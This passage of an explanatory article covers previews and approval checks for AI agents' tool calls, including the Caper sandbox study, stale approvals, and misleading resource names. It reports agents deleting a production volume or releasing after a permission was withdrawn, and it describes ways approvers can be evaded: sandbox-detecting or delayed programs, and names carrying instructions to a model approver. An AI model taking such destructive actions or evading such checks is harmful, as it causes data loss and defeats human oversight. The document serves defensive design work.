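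Caper's report is the part most relevant to tool design. A typical command produces tens of kilobytes of raw records, nearly all irrelevant. The report keeps the changed files (with the changes themselves, if the files are small), attempted connections, output, and any reading of passwords or keys, and it notes any omissions. In one case, a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies read a file of credentials and tried to connect to outside addresses. The report on it was 3.4 kilobytes, compared with 165 kilobytes for the raw record.

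The main test had 102 dangerous tasks. In each, the researchers hid the harm in a program that the user had asked the agent to run. The program did its job but also deleted or overwrote an unrelated file. Each dangerous task was paired with a harmless one that had the same request and command. An approver that sees only the command can't do well on both kinds of task, because it has to treat the two tasks in each pair alike.

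| System | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | none |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS, which shows the agent its changes afterwards | 35.3% | none |
| Caper's approver without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

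Dangerous tasks ended in harm 35.3 to 94.1% of the time with the six existing systems, compared with 7.8% with Caper. The comparison puts YoloFS at a disadvantage because it is designed to have a person review all the changes at the end, and the test omitted that review. The gap between Caper and the other systems is still far too large to be due to chance.

The last three rows use the same approver model, so comparing them shows how much the information helps. Without the report, the model erred toward refusal and blocked more than half of the harmless programs. A model's prediction of the effects reduced harm further than observation did, but it didn't help the approver recognise harmless programs. For example, the predicting model couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every harmless compiled program. A developer who has a model guess a tool's effects to save work should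 expect many needless refusals.

When Wu and colleagues hid the contents of the changes, so that the approver could see that a file had changed but not how, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. All of the increase came from overwritten files, which look much like edited ones in a list of files, whereas deletions are obvious. This suggests that "1 document updated" is a poor preview of an action that replaces a whole document with a blank page.

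The reasons for refusals were also useful. In one task, a database update also dropped three tables, and the approver noticed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. After the refusal, the agent made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user wanted. With Caper, the agent completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks without damage, compared with 22.5% with YoloFS. Checking each command took about three seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model.

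The test was probably easier than ordinary work in one respect, because the harmless programs damaged nothing and the approver rarely had to decide whether an odd side effect was acceptable. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, Caper's advantage was smaller but still clear, with 6.7% of tasks ending in harm, compared with 14.8 to 21.2% for the other systems. A weaker approver model also benefited less from the report. Its needless refusals fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but it let slightly more harm through.

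Wu and colleagues didn't test programs written to fool Caper. Such a program might detect the sandbox and behave well, or wait a week before doing any damage.

### Why a remote service has to cooperate

Caper works because the container holds both things that determine the effect, the code (S in the formula above) and the current state. For a call to a remote service, both are on somebody else's computer, so a client can't take a snapshot of Railway, delete a volume to see what happens and then restore it.

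If PocketOS's agent had run under Caper, the deletion would have failed because the network was off. The report would have shown an attempt to connect to Railway, and perhaps that the command had read a file containing a token. That might well have been enough reason to refuse. But Caper couldn't have reported that the volume held production data or that deleting it would also delete the backups, because that information never entered the container.

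Wu and colleagues suggest sending such traffic to a stand-in that records each request and returns a made-up answer. The approver then sees only the request, here `volumeDelete` and an ID, and learns nothing new. Trying the call on a copy of the service has the weakness that Atlassian found in its staging system, which didn't contain the customers' IDs.

A remote service can help by offering the price quotes, trial runs and temporary reservations that Trofimov and Novikov list. It can also delay a deletion. The deletion still goes ahead unless somebody objects, but the delay gives people time to see the result.

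Even a service that supports previews can't show every consequence in advance. An agent that negotiates for a user can't find out how the other side will respond without making an offer. A mail server can show who will receive a message and how many of them are outside the company, but not what they will do after reading it. For these calls, the preview can cover only what happens up to the moment of sending, and the approver has to judge what might follow.

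Previews from separate services also can't guarantee that the whole plan will work. In the travel example above, both quotes can be right and within budget, but the hotel may sell its last room while the agent is paying for the flight. If both services can hold a reservation, the agent can wait until it has both holds before paying for either. If the flight is non-refundable and the airline offers no hold, the agent should probably secure the hotel first.

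### Can the approver trust the preview?

The server writes its own preview, so a dishonest server can write a false one. This matters less with a hosting company, which already has the customer's data and could delete it without waiting for a request. A false preview is more dangerous when a third party's tool sits between the client and the service, because the tool might show the deletion of a test volume but request the deletion of a different one. The client can reduce this risk by looking up the volume's ID directly with the hosting company, or by giving the tool a token that doesn't work on production. Outside auditors could also vouch for the tool, as they do for the files that explain blockchain transactions.

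Honest mistakes are probably more common. If one piece of code writes the preview and another performs the deletion, a programmer can change the deletion code and forget to update the preview. Many tool descriptions become inaccurate in the same way. The best protection is to use the same code for both, as Kubernetes does, and have the preview stop before the final step. It also helps if the server reports what it removed. A company could then occasionally delete a test volume and compare the report with the preview. This was impossible with Railway because its reply was just `true`.

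### When the facts change after approval

A preview can go out of date before the approver answers. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had already fixed. In five, the approval remained valid after a relevant change, such as somebody rewriting the approved script. In the other 12, the product did something that the approval hadn't covered, even though nothing had changed.

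The remedy is to check again at the moment the server makes the change, as part of the same operation. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar check if the arguments change after review. The server has to compare the right things, though. Santos-Grueiro gives an example with a support ticket:

1. Someone approves a change to version 7 of the ticket (approval 3).
2. The ticket moves on to version 8.
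3. Someone approves the change for version 8 (approval 4), then withdraws that approval.

Approval 3 is still live but is for a different version, and approval 4 is for version 8 but is not live. If a server checks separately for a live approval and for one that matches the version, both checks pass even though nobody currently approves the change to version 8. The server has to check that a single approval meets both conditions.

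Santos-Grueiro also tested whether the agents would notice such changes themselves. In a set of coding tasks, someone withdrew the permission to publish to production while the agent was working. When the service checked only that the files and target were unchanged, it accepted all 12 forbidden releases. When it also rechecked the permission, it accepted none. In 11 of 12 cases where the agent had received no warning, it then published to a staging system it was allowed to use. The extra check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

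For the volume deletion, the company has to decide which facts an approval should depend on. The database changes every few seconds, so an approval tied to its exact contents would always be out of date. If the approval were tied only to the volume's ID, it would stay valid even after a colleague attached the volume to a third service. A sensible rule is to record the facts that might change the approver's mind and ask again if any of them changes. Here, those facts are the environment, the services using the volume and its backups. The rule needs some tolerance, since a new nightly backup shouldn't invalidate an approval given the evening before.

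### Misleading names and unread text

People choose names carelessly and don't update them. A volume called "test-old" may have held the production database since an emergency two years ago. The preview should therefore show the name beside facts the server has measured. An approver who sees "test-old" next to "1,900 requests in the past hour" has a reason to stop.

Names can also be deliberately misleading. Somebody could name a volume "empty, safe to delete", and those words would appear in the middle of the prompt. The client should put user-chosen names in quotation marks, shorten very long ones and keep them separate from the server's own statements. This matters even more when the approver is a model, because a name could contain an instruction. Caper tells its approver to treat everything in the report as evidence and ignore any instructions in it, which is sensible but depends on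 the model obeying.

The preview above has more than 60 words, so people may also skip it. Putting the most important fact first may help, as it seemed to in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, although the difference was uncertain. The preview can also omit lines that report nothing unusual. For an empty, unused test volume with no backups, one line is enough: "Delete the empty test volume 'scratch'?"

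Because the preview consists of separate facts, software can also read it. An administrator could block agents from deleting any volume that has received requests in the past day, and let them delete empty test volumes without asking. Neither rule is possible when the call contains only an ID. The first would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion even if nobody had reviewed it. It would not protect a rarely used archive, so a person should still approve deleting one, with the date of the last backup shown near the top of the preview.
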